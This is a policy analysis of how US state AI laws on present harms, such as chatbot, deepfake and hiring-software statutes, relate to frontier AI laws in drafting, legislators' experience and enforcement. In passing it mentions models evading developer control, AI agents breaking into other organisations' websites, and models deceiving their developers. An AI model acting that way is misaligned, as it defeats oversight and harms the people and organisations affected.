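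The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who assess or manage serious risks when those employees report, with reasonable cause, a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting process by January 1, 2027.

The text of Connecticut's section very probably comes from California. The quoted phrase is in SB 53's whistleblower chapter, and the RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules to copy. Connecticut's section also matches that chapter in counting theft of model weights that results in death, injury or property damage, whereas SB 53's incident-reporting rules for developers count the theft only if someone dies or is injured.

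Connecticut left out most of the rest of what frontier AI laws require, including safety frameworks, incident reports and audits. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*, the law borrows "the language of frontier AI laws, but not the full architecture". The penalty is at most $1,000 per violation, compared with $1 million in California for breaking the main transparency rules.

Copying only part of a law also caused problems:

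- Connecticut defines catastrophic risk by what a "frontier model" might do, but the section never defines a frontier model. A court would probably assume that it means a model above the compute threshold.
- California counts a model that evades its developer's control as one source of catastrophic risk. Connecticut omits this. An engineer who warns a manager that a model has escaped its controls may therefore have to show that it could help make a weapon, launch a cyberattack or commit a serious crime.

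There is only weak evidence that negotiators gave up the other frontier duties to save the chatbot rules, as expected under the displacement argument. According to the Office of Legislative Research, a Senate amendment in April 2026 changed the frontier provisions and removed six other sets of provisions, including some on synthetic digital content. Lamont's caution about AI laws may explain the modest frontier section just as well.

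It is also unclear how much the omnibus helped, since a short whistleblower bill might have passed alone. But the whistleblower section did become law in Connecticut, which had no full frontier law, and legislators there can expand it later.

SB 5 also shows that provisions in the same bill need not share text. The chatbot sections use a definition of AI close to the OECD's, while the frontier section follows California's wording. Violations of the chatbot rules count as unfair trade practices under the state's consumer protection law, but the frontier section has its own penalty. The frontier section seems to be based on SB 53 rather than on the bill's chatbot rules.

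### Auditors who could serve both kinds of law

Shared institutions could matter more than shared wording. Illinois's audit requirement and laws that require bias audits both depend on competent, independent auditors. A state that sets up a way to check auditors for one kind of law can use it for the other.

SB 315 also has its own rules for audits. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted documents, but can require that they be read on its premises and not copied. It then has to publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days. The law doesn't create a register of approved auditors, so developers will mostly decide for themselves who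 qualifies.

California's AB 1405, taken up in 2026, provides for AI auditors to enroll in a state agency's registry and for the public to report misconduct. The registry isn't specific to one type of harm, so it could list both a firm that tests hiring software and a firm that audits frontier developers.

Under the original 2025 version of SB 813, a bill by California state senator Jerry McNerney, the attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify the safety of AI models and applications. Certified developers would have gained a defense in some lawsuits over injuries or property damage. A certifier could have used the same basic procedure for chatbots, medical software or frontier models.

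Connecticut plans to try something similar on a small scale. SB 5, as amended in April, has the state's consumer protection department approve up to five organisations for a pilot program in which third parties check compliance with state AI and privacy laws.

These schemes can share administration, such as enrollment, conflict-of-interest rules and complaints, but little else, because their audits require different expertise. An auditor of hiring software can compare how often it selects men and women. An auditor under SB 315 has to judge whether a developer followed its own framework, which may include tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Few people can do the second kind of audit, and a registry wouldn't train more of them.

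California also doesn't yet require frontier audits, so a shared registry of auditors would serve present-harm laws first. SB 53 requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators but doesn't require them to hire any. The registry could still help a later frontier bill, because its sponsor could use an existing list of auditors instead of asking the state to pay for a new one. So far this is only a possibility, and Illinois required frontier audits without first having such a registry.

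### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the strongest example of a present-harm bill that came to include frontier rules. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI systems according to their use, with the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. It had no special duties for general-purpose models.

The EU's AI Act was still under negotiation when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for developers of foundation models. That autumn France, Germany and Italy objected to such binding rules, and the dispute threatened to delay the whole law. Negotiators reached a deal in December. The final Act, adopted in 2024, gives developers of general-purpose models documentation and copyright duties, and adds safety duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model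 has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

The model duties began to apply in August 2025. The high-risk duties were due a year later, but the EU postponed them in 2026. The model duties, which negotiators had added, therefore took effect before much of the Commission's original proposal.

The EU AI Act is good evidence that bills on present harms ease the passage of frontier laws. When ChatGPT suddenly made general-purpose models a political issue, opening what Kingdon calls a policy window, the EU already had a well-advanced AI bill to which frontier rules could be added. Without that bill, the rules would have had to wait for a new proposal, and the AI Act itself had taken three years.

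American state legislators have less reason to add frontier rules to a pending bill, though. In the EU, only the Commission can normally propose a law, so the Parliament had a strong reason to amend the bill it already had. A state senator who wants a frontier law can introduce a new bill the next session. The single-subject rules in many state constitutions would also make such a large late addition difficult.

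The 2023 dispute also shows that frontier provisions can delay rules on present harms. They nearly held up the rules on hiring and credit.

The delay to the high-risk duties resembles Colorado's, and both probably happened because rules on hiring and lending affect far more companies than rules on the largest models do.

Some wording in the American frontier laws may come from Europe. The European Parliament's 2023 draft of the AI Act defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". SB 53 uses both quoted phrases, and New York and Illinois repeat them. The final EU law replaced this definition with "general-purpose AI model", so California's drafters must have relied on the earlier draft or on something based on it. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly cited the EU Act explicitly. It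 would have treated developers as meeting one of its duties if they had a similar safety protocol and agreed to follow the safety requirements under Article 56, which covers codes of practice for general-purpose models.

### Borrowed words that fit badly

Drafters who reuse a term can also inherit the disputes over it. Colorado's task force spent months without agreeing on when software was a "substantial factor" in a decision. Connecticut's SB 5 uses the same term for hiring software but, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, defines it more narrowly. SB 5 requires the system to "meaningfully alter" the outcome, while Colorado's 2024 law also covered systems that were only capable of altering it. SB 5 also avoids the term "algorithmic discrimination", which Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) says has drawn scrutiny in other states.

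The frontier laws use neither term, so they avoided both disputes. In this respect, they may have benefited from borrowing so little from earlier AI laws. If SB 53 had extended SB 205's duty of reasonable care to catastrophic risks, it would probably have faced the same dispute over what reasonable care means.

Other words mean different things in the two kinds of law. Under SB 205, a bank that used AI to assess loan applications was a deployer. Under SB 53, to "deploy" a model is to make it available to someone else, so the developer deploys it and the bank has no duties. A legislator who combined the two laws without noticing the difference could impose frontier duties on thousands of ordinary businesses.

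New terms can cause just as much trouble. All three frontier laws count some cyberattacks as catastrophic risks, but none defines a cyberattack. Connecticut's definition requires both unauthorised access and damage to the integrity or availability of data or systems. Under that definition, secretly copying a hospital's records wouldn't be a cyberattack if the originals remained intact and available, though it might still count as theft.

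### Frontier text in chatbot bills

Text has also moved from frontier laws into present-harm bills. Illinois's HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have required both frontier developers and large chatbot providers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a plan for public safety and child protection. California's SB 53 uses almost exactly these words for its safety frameworks. HB 4705 also has a system much like California's for developers, chatbot providers and the public to report safety incidents.

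In this case a frontier law made a child-safety bill easier to write. One bill could cover both subjects because in each the state asks a company to explain how it will prevent harm and then holds it to that explanation. The bill still kept some duties separate, such as third-party audits, which applied only to large frontier developers.

A chatbot bill can reuse the published plan and the reporting system from a frontier law, but it has to define harm differently. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers only large-scale harm from a single incident. A chatbot that encourages self-harm usually endangers one user at a time, so it could hurt many children over several months without causing such an incident.

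## Legislators who move from present-harm bills to frontier bills

Legislators can use what they learned from one bill when they work on another, even if the bills share no text. A senator who has passed a deepfake law already knows things that a newcomer to AI would have to learn, and that knowledge could make a later frontier bill easier to write and pass.

At least one frontier law, Illinois's SB 315, fits this account, because its chief sponsor had earlier carried six bills on deepfakes and digital replicas. But the sponsor of California's SB 53 could learn from his earlier frontier bill, which failed. Sponsors can also get help from safety groups and AI companies.

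### What a first AI bill could teach

A first AI bill could save its sponsor time on the next one in four ways, though each leaves gaps.

| What the sponsor learns | How it lowers the cost of a frontier bill | What the sponsor still has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary, such as how to define AI | Drafting takes fewer rounds, and the sponsor can spot a definition that covers too much | Terms such as model weights and training compute |
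| Which experts and lobbyists to call | The sponsor can find witnesses and hear complaints before the first hearing | Who understands biological weapons or loss of control |
| How companies negotiate | The sponsor can decide early which deadlines or penalties to give up | What a frontier developer can actually test or disclose |
| Which objections recur | Answers on cost, vague terms and the patchwork of state laws are ready | Objections specific to frontier bills, such as a shortage of auditors |

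Many officials had a lot to learn when AI became a major political subject. Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Only 30% felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI in their jobs, while 52% did not. The respondents were county, city and township officials, who have less staff than most state legislators, and both surveys came before most of the state AI laws. The results still suggest that a first bill could teach its sponsor a great deal.

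### What frontier sponsors did before

The table gives the main AI bills that three sponsors carried before their frontier measures.

| Sponsor | Earlier AI bills | Frontier measure |
|---|---|---|
| Mary Edly-Allen, Illinois | HB 2123 on deepfakes (2023); SB 2786 on digital forgeries (January 2024); SB 3325 and SB 3705 on artists and digital replicas (February 2024); HB 4762 and HB 4875, also on artists (May 2024) | SB 315 (2026) |
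| James Maroney, Connecticut | Algorithmic discrimination bills (2024 and 2025) | One section of SB 5 (2026) |
| Scott Wiener, California | SB 1047, a frontier bill (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |

Edly-Allen, a Democratic state senator, has the longest record of present-harm bills. HB 2123, which lets people sue over deepfakes of themselves, passed the Senate in May 2023, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen passes measure to crack down on harmful "deepfakes"* (2023), and later became law. She introduced the next three bills, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB2786* (2024), *SB3325* (2024) and *SB3705* (2024). In May 2024 she also worked on two House bills, one of them the subject of Illinois Senate Democrats' *Senator Edly-Allen advances measure to protect artists from AI* (2024). Some of these six bills cover the same ideas.

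Maroney also started with present harms, but Connecticut's SB 5 is weaker evidence because only its whistleblower section concerns frontier developers. Wiener's case is evidence against this pattern, because SB 1047 probably prepared him for SB 53 better than a deepfake bill could have. It dealt with the same subject and had already taken him through hearings, negotiations with developers and a veto.

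Other sponsors had a technical or business background. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, trained as a computer scientist and worked in the technology industry. Doug Fiefia, who sponsored Utah's frontier bill, used to work at Google. They may have needed less help with technical vocabulary than most legislators, regardless of which bills they had carried before.

Two of the three sponsors in the table sponsored a present-harm bill first, but that isn't a reliable rate. A proper count would include every earlier AI bill by Bores, Fiefia, Daniel Didech (the House sponsor of SB 315) and the sponsors of frontier bills that failed.

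### What carried over in Illinois

The most direct link between Edly-Allen's work on present harms and SB 315 is a definition of AI. SB 315 borrows it from the state's Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act, and her SB 3705 was a bill of that name. She may have suggested the borrowing, or a legislative lawyer may have looked for a definition already in state law. Either way, it probably saved only a little drafting.

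Edly-Allen also knew some of the lobbyists. In a statement on HB 4875, published by Illinois Senate Democrats, she thanked the Motion Picture Association, the Software Alliance and TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, for their work on the bill. In 2026, TechNet objected to SB 315's audits. Its representative told a committee that the state would make private companies reach "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Edly-Allen's earlier work with TechNet may have helped her predict its position, but it didn't win the group's support for the audits.

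The experts on catastrophic risk came from elsewhere. According to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026), Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which had backed SB 53 in California, testified that three leading companies had found in their own safety evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. A legislator working on performers' contracts would be unlikely to learn this or meet the people who study it.

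Edly-Allen's earlier bills gave her practice in negotiating. For a later bill on recording artists, she used wording that both the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Motion Picture Association had approved, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances measure to protect artists from AI*. Legislators made similar compromises on SB 315. CBS News reports that amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments clarified who could conduct an audit, what it should include and how to protect proprietary information. But many legislators who have never worked on AI can also negotiate wording that both sides accept.

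Some objections to SB 315 were similar to complaints businesses had made about Colorado's discrimination law. Jeremy Kudon, who leads a startup coalition, the American Innovators Network, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers, although SB 315 requires audits only from large developers.

Another objection was specific to SB 315. An opponent told a House committee that the bill "requires companies to hire auditors who don't exist", according to NPR Illinois' *AI security debate emerges as “one of the most important issues”* (2026). Didech answered that the House's AI working group had looked into the question. He told CBS News that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the audits. The research therefore came from a group of lawmakers rather than from either sponsor's experience with deepfakes.

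Edly-Allen's earlier bills, HB 2123 and HB 4875, let the people harmed sue, but her frontier bill, SB 315, rules out private lawsuits, as New York's frontier law does.

### The multistate working group

Legislators can also learn from colleagues in other states. After his 2024 bill failed, Maroney led a bipartisan group that met regularly by video call to learn about AI and discuss possible laws. Its members came from nearly every state, according to MultiState's *Consumer Protection Bills Addressing Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025). The group settled on the main requirements of the Colorado and Connecticut discrimination bills, and members planned to introduce versions in at least a dozen states in 2025.

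This seems to be the Future of Privacy Forum working group to which Dean Ball traced the discrimination bills. He reported in Hyperdimensional that nearly every legislator on its steering committee had introduced one. Whether or not the forum coordinated the bills, such a network can evidently help an idea spread to many states within a year.

There is little sign that the frontier laws spread through the same network, though it could spread such bills, since its members already know each other and have practice adapting a shared text. Illinois legislators modeled SB 315 on the California and New York laws in response to industry lobbyists who wanted a "de facto" national standard, according to Shaw Local. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in favor of the bill. Illinois therefore had connections to the earlier frontier bills through companies and the Secure AI Project, and did not need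 Maroney's group.

The two networks may be starting to merge. According to Keith, Fiefia said in December 2026 that state lawmakers were working across party lines on AI safety, transparency and consumer protection. If the same legislators now discuss all three subjects, those who joined to work on discrimination could also hear about frontier bills.

### State AI committees and catastrophic risk

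Many states have also set up committees to study AI and recommend policy. *Regulating AI* found such committees in 31 states and analysed reports from the 18 that had published one. It compared the risks in those reports with those in an academic database built from 65 documents.

| Risk | Share of research documents | Share of committee reports |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 70% | 61% |
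| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 40% | 44% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 25% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

The committees discussed present harms about as often as researchers did, or more often, but they rarely discussed catastrophic risk. The 16% for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm is three of the 18 reports. The study's text gives 13%, which doesn't match any whole number of reports. A legislator who learned about AI only from these reports would know much more about biased software than about the risks that frontier laws cover.

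The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the database consists of documents written to classify AI risks, while some committees were asked only how state agencies should use AI. Most of the reports also date from 2024 or earlier. California's entry is a 2023 report on generative AI, so the study leaves out the 2025 report on frontier models that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047.

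Committees can still introduce legislators to useful people. Connecticut's committee heard from more than 20 speakers over seven meetings. But most of the people legislators meet this way may come from companies. Of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's report, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups.

*Regulating AI* cites earlier research that found states with AI committees more likely to pass consumer protection laws. There is no comparable finding for frontier laws. California and Illinois are among the 18 states with reports, but New York isn't, and most of the 18 have no frontier law.

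### The selection objection

Edly-Allen may have sponsored both kinds of bill simply because she cares about AI. In that case her deepfake bills didn't lead to SB 315, even though they came first.

Sponsors' records can be misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 legislators are interested in AI. Eighty sponsor a present-harm bill and ten sponsor a frontier bill, and neither choice affects the other. On average, eight of the ten frontier sponsors will also have sponsored a present-harm bill. Someone who counted only frontier sponsors might conclude that 80% of them had learned from present-harm bills, though none had.

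The useful comparison is between legislators who have sponsored a present-harm bill and those who haven't. In this example, 10% of each group sponsor a frontier bill (eight of 80 and two of 20), so the comparison shows no effect. If the rate were clearly higher in the first group, it would be more plausible that work on present-harm bills leads legislators to frontier bills, though a greater existing interest in AI could also explain the difference.

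The order of the bills is also weak evidence. States were already passing deepfake laws in 2023, before Wiener's SB 1047 made frontier bills a major subject in 2024, so a legislator who had followed AI from the start would usually have sponsored a present-harm bill first.

Several experienced sponsors of present-harm bills did not go on to lead a frontier law:

- Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz sponsored HB 4875 in the Illinois House, according to Petersen (2024), in *AI regulations aim to end racism in the workplace*, and worked with Edly-Allen on a later bill for recording artists. She became a chief co-sponsor of SB 315 but did not lead it.
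- Robert Rodriguez carried Colorado's discrimination law in 2024 and then several attempts to rewrite it. Few state legislators can have spent more time negotiating over AI, yet Colorado has no frontier law.
- Most of the states where members of the multistate group introduced discrimination bills also have no frontier law.

These cases show that experience with present-harm bills isn't enough to produce a frontier law, but it could make one more or less likely. Two years of fighting over a discrimination law might teach a legislator how to negotiate with technology companies, or convince them never to sponsor another broad AI bill.

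Legislative leaders also affect who sponsors a bill. Senate President Don Harmon filed SB 315 in January 2025, according to LegiScan. Edly-Allen became its chief sponsor on May 12, 2026, the day before legislators announced it as part of a package of eight bills. When it reached the House, Speaker Emanuel "Chris" Welch was its chief sponsor for less than a day before Didech took over.

Leaders may have wanted Edly-Allen as the sponsor because of her work on deepfakes. If so, her earlier bills helped the frontier bill by making her a credible sponsor. But the same reasoning would have favored Gong-Gershowitz in the House, and Didech became the sponsor there. A bill with this much support from leaders probably depended less on its sponsor's skill than most bills do.

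Legislators can also become more willing to regulate AI without having sponsored an AI bill. In the surveys by Hatz and colleagues, the share of local officials who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys is a more likely explanation than experience with AI bills, since most of these officials didn't expect to make AI policy in the next few years.

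### What experience changes

Research on legislators in general suggests that experience makes them more effective, but by less than being in the majority party or chairing a committee does. Bucchianeri and colleagues found that each additional term in a chamber was associated with an effectiveness score about 0.03 higher. The increase associated with majority party membership matched that of about 12 additional terms, and the increase for committee chairs matched that of about 16. In state senates, where Edly-Allen, Maroney and Wiener all served, the increase per term was only about 0.01.

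Most of the improvement came in a legislator's first three terms, although committee chairs kept improving after that. Scores also tended to persist, with a correlation of 0.66 between a legislator's scores in consecutive terms when party control hadn't changed. That could be because legislators retain what they learn, but also because some are better at the job from the start.

These scores cover bills on every subject, so they can't show whether legislators learn more about frontier bills from working on a chatbot bill than from working on a road bill. A researcher interviewed in Niskanen Center's *Can we make legislators more effective* describes a project to score state legislators separately in 18 policy areas. Such scores could help test whether success comes from knowing a subject or from general skill, but a category as broad as technology would still combine present-harm and frontier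 AI bills.

Studies of specialisation and earlier careers give only indirect evidence:

- Volden and Wiseman (2020), in *Foxes vs. Hedgehogs*, studied members of Congress from 1973 to 2016. The most effective had a balanced set of bills, neither scattered over many subjects nor confined to one. Sponsoring several AI bills may therefore help, as long as the legislator works on other subjects too.
- Hansen and Treul (2024), in *Prior Experience and State Legislative Effectiveness*, found that lawyers were the only occupational group who seemed to be more effective than their colleagues. A technical career may make a legislator more likely to choose a frontier bill, but this study gives no reason to expect that it makes the bill more likely to pass.

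### Turnover and term limits

What a legislator learns is of little use to the chamber once they leave. Bucchianeri and colleagues found that the gap in effectiveness between first-term and more senior majority-party members was about 0.09 points smaller in states with term limits. This is consistent with term limits preventing legislators from building up experience, but the result was only weakly significant and did not appear in the minority party.

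Colorado's term limits allow House members four consecutive two-year terms. If they do most of their learning in the first three, they have only one term left to use it all. Term limits may matter less for moving from one AI bill to another, which can happen quickly. Edly-Allen's deepfake bill passed the Senate in 2023, and SB 315 passed three years later.

Committee staff and groups such as the Secure AI Project can also preserve knowledge by advising a new sponsor after the old one has gone. Committee chairs had a smaller advantage over other members in chambers with more staff per legislator, perhaps because staff can supply some of the expertise that ordinary members lack.

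Legislators can also learn from other states' frontier laws. Fiefia withdrew his bill in 2026 but plans to reintroduce it. Utah lawmakers are considering whether to require audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Illinois has already written rules on both, and these are probably a better guide for a Utah sponsor than any bill on deepfakes.

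## Enforcement capacity spread across many statutes

Present-harm laws can also weaken frontier laws after both have passed. Most state AI laws rely on the attorney general to enforce them, so each new one adds work for the same lawyers and the few technical specialists who advise them. If those people spend all their time on chatbot complaints, nobody may look closely at a developer's account of a dangerous model. But an office that has investigated several chatbot companies knows how to get a company's records and which experts to hire, and it would need that knowledge for a frontier case.

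### Who enforces AI laws in five states

The table lists some of the main AI measures in five states.

| State | Measure | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53, frontier models | Attorney general; the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports |
| California | SB 243, companion chatbots | Injured users, who can sue; the Office of Suicide Prevention receives annual reports |
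| California | Privacy rules on ADMT | California Privacy Protection Agency and attorney general |
| New York | RAISE Act, frontier models | Attorney general; a new office called DIGIT receives registrations and reports |
| New York | Companion chatbot laws | Attorney general |
| New York City | Local Law 144, hiring software | City consumer protection department |
| Colorado | SB 189, ADMT | Attorney general |
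| Colorado | HB 1263, chatbots | Attorney general |
| Texas | HB 149, intentional discrimination and other banned uses | Attorney general |
| Illinois | SB 315, frontier models | Attorney general |
| Illinois | HB 3773, AI in employment | Department of Human Rights |

The attorney general has a role in eight of these 11 measures, including all three frontier laws. Present-harm laws and frontier laws are therefore most likely to compete for enforcement capacity in investigations and lawsuits. They compete less over incoming reports, because California and New York send frontier reports to other offices.

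New York has gone furthest in having one team enforce both kinds of law. On November 17, 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), it will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and help enforce laws on chatbots and on harmful intimate images, including AI-generated ones. Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) also lists laws on synthetic performers and data security, and describes ASSET as apparently the first state enforcement team to work only on AI. In late November, the office was still hiring lawyers for the unit.

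New York set aside $10.4 million to carry out the RAISE Act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, while Colorado gave its attorney general $46,190 for SB 189. New York's money pays for computer systems and a new team, but Colorado's covers only the extra work for an existing office, so the difference in effort is smaller than the difference in budgets.

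### What one law takes to enforce

Colorado's SB 189 adds to the attorney general's work by requiring new rules. According to the Colorado Department of Law (2026), the attorney general must write rules by January 1, 2027 on what companies must tell people after an adverse decision and on how people can use their rights to correct data and ask for human review. The attorney general may also write rules on the rest of the law.

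*SB 26-189* (Armstrong and Vivek, 2026), the legislature's official cost estimate, allowed for 0.4 of a full-time lawyer for one year, or roughly 800 hours, and nothing the year after. *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (McLeer, 2026) reports that an earlier estimate of $100,403 and 0.8 of a position was lowered because of new information from the Department of Law.

The rulemaking took up most of the time between the signing in May and the deadline. Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives this schedule:

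- Informal comments on a paper of background and questions closed on July 13.
- The department filed draft rules on August 11.
- Comments received by September 4 could influence a second draft, due by September 23.
- Formal comments were due to close on October 26.

The department adopted final rules in November, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). The attorney general then had to issue a formal opinion on them. The rules become final 20 days after publication, so they would have to be published by December 12 to be final by January 1.

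The hardest question was when software "materially influences" a decision. Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* reports that the August draft offered two tests and asked the public to choose. Under both, the state would presume influence in some common situations. For example, if a landlord's software gave an applicant a low score, a manager saw it, and the landlord rejected the applicant, the landlord would have to show that the manager had decided on other grounds. A well-written rule can save investigators a lot of work, because without this presumption they would have to determine how much the score had mattered.

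The same package includes rules for Colorado's new chatbot law, HB 1263, although that law didn't require any rules. The attorney general wanted to clarify, among other things, what chatbot operators must put in their annual reports. Handling both laws together meant one draft and one round of comments instead of two. A frontier law could share a rulemaking in the same way, but people who comment on loan software would have little to contribute on biological weapons.

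The office then has to handle the reports and complaints it receives. Chatbot operators start filing annual reports on July 1, 2027, according to National Law Review's *The Statute Was the Threat. The Rule is the Invoice*, which argues that the definition covers even a mortgage company's virtual assistant. If that's right, the office could receive reports from many businesses that don't think of themselves as AI companies. SB 189 doesn't require regular reports, so the state will mostly learn about violations from complaints. Armstrong and Vivek expected the department to rank these among all its complaints about deceptive trade practices and investigate as resources allow. A complaint about hiring software would therefore compete with other AI complaints and with complaints about, for example, car sales.

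Investigations and lawsuits take longer. Until 2030, a 60-day period for fixing violations delays most lawsuits further. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation. The state also has to defend the law against xAI, whose lawsuit has put enforcement on hold.

All of the $46,190 was for writing rules. The estimate included no money for engineers to test a company's software, and none for handling complaints, on the assumption that the department could absorb the few extra ones expected. If Colorado passed a frontier law in 2027, the state would have an office with experience writing AI rules but no additional permanent staff from SB 189.

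A present-harm law can also take up the time of technical staff in agencies that use AI themselves. Colorado's courts asked for seven positions to comply with SB 205, because their probation software gives people risk scores. They got half a position, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025).

### The audit of New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 provides the best evidence of what happens when an agency enforces an AI law poorly. Employers that use automated tools to hire or promote people must get an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces these rules.

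New York's State Comptroller examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, the period given in DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the department had missed, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's employer guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's report called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

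Some problems arose before complaints reached the department. N'dure, who writes about employment, reports that 75% of test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools went badly. The Comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2025), says the department also struggled to identify violations when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit. Job applicants often didn't know that software had screened them, so they had no reason to complain.

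The 17 are possible violations, and 32 companies are too few to estimate how many of the city's employers break the law. But the department and the Comptroller got very different results for the same companies, which is good evidence that the department's reviews were missing possible violations.

Frontier laws avoid the problem of finding the companies they cover, because there are only a few large developers and New York makes them register. The problem with compliance reviews could easily recur, though, because an official who reads a developer's safety framework has to notice what is missing from it, which is harder than checking whether an employer has posted a bias audit.

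### The cases so far

There is little enforcement of frontier laws to study yet. California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws don't start until January 2027.

Attorneys general have been more active under older laws. Legal 500 reports that many states have sued AI companies over harmful chatbot conversations, generally under broad consumer protection law. In December 2025, James and 41 other attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, demanding better chatbot safeguards, according to MLex's *Major tech companies face push from US states for chatbot safeguards* (2025). Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026) reports that in October 2026, 40 attorneys general raised concerns in the bankruptcy of Character Technologies, whose chatbot platform held many private conversations.

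These offices would therefore have some AI work, including chatbot cases, even without new AI statutes. A chatbot law might make those cases quicker, since it is easier to show that a company had no protocol for suicidal users than to prove that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

States are also starting to apply consumer law to frontier incidents. According to Legal 500, a few have sued, or are considering suing, over AI agents that unexpectedly broke into other organisations' websites. Lawyers who learned about AI companies from chatbot cases could use that knowledge in these suits. But consumer law can't replace a frontier law, because it usually applies only after harm and doesn't require developers to report near misses.

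### How California and New York staff their frontier laws

New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is in charge of carrying out the RAISE Act. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that the office hired its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, on September 21, 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect. Gilman is a technology lawyer who was head of compliance at an AI security company.

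DIGIT also had help from staff at the state's Department of Financial Services with expertise in cybersecurity, AI and technology regulation, who were already working on the law, and the state planned more hires, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The existing staff's experience seems to come at least partly from supervising banks and insurers, so it's only weak evidence that work on present-harm AI laws prepared them.

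The state will also get outside technical help from a new center at Binghamton University. The center, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. This gives New York access to researchers it might struggle to hire as civil servants, but it also makes part of the state's oversight dependent on the center's continued funding.

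In California, frontier incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. Chatbot complaints go elsewhere, so they can't cause the office to overlook an incident report, but a bad fire season might. SB 53 also requires the office to send the legislature and governor a report on the incidents, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, according to the bill's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. An emergency office is used to handling urgent warnings but has less reason to employ people who can judge whether a model deceived its developer.

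### Whether daily complaints crowd out rare reports

Chatbot complaints may displace catastrophic-risk reports because they arrive constantly and come from identifiable victims, often children, while catastrophic-risk reports are rare and may describe something that never happened. An elected attorney general also gets more credit for helping a grieving family than for reading a risk assessment. Thirteen new attorneys general take office in January 2027, according to Legal 500, and some of them campaigned on AI safety or algorithmic pricing. Democrats won five offices from Republicans, including the one in Texas, as Lau and colleagues report. Enforcement of a law like Texas's HB 149 depends heavily on the attorney general's priorities.

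The opposite argument is that chatbot cases justify hiring people whom frontier enforcement will also need. A state may not hire a machine learning specialist just to handle two frontier incident reports a year, but it might hire one who works mostly on chatbots and hiring software and can help when a frontier report arrives.

New York partly supports the second argument, because ASSET combines both kinds of work and is meant to give the rest of the attorney general's office technical help. But the frontier law may help enforcement of the other laws more than they help enforcement of the frontier law. James announced ASSET six weeks before the RAISE Act was due to take effect, and enforcing that act was one of its main jobs. If the specialists were hired because of the RAISE Act, the frontier law is adding capacity for chatbot enforcement. Colorado, which has two present-harm laws and no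 frontier law, planned no permanent new staff for SB 189.

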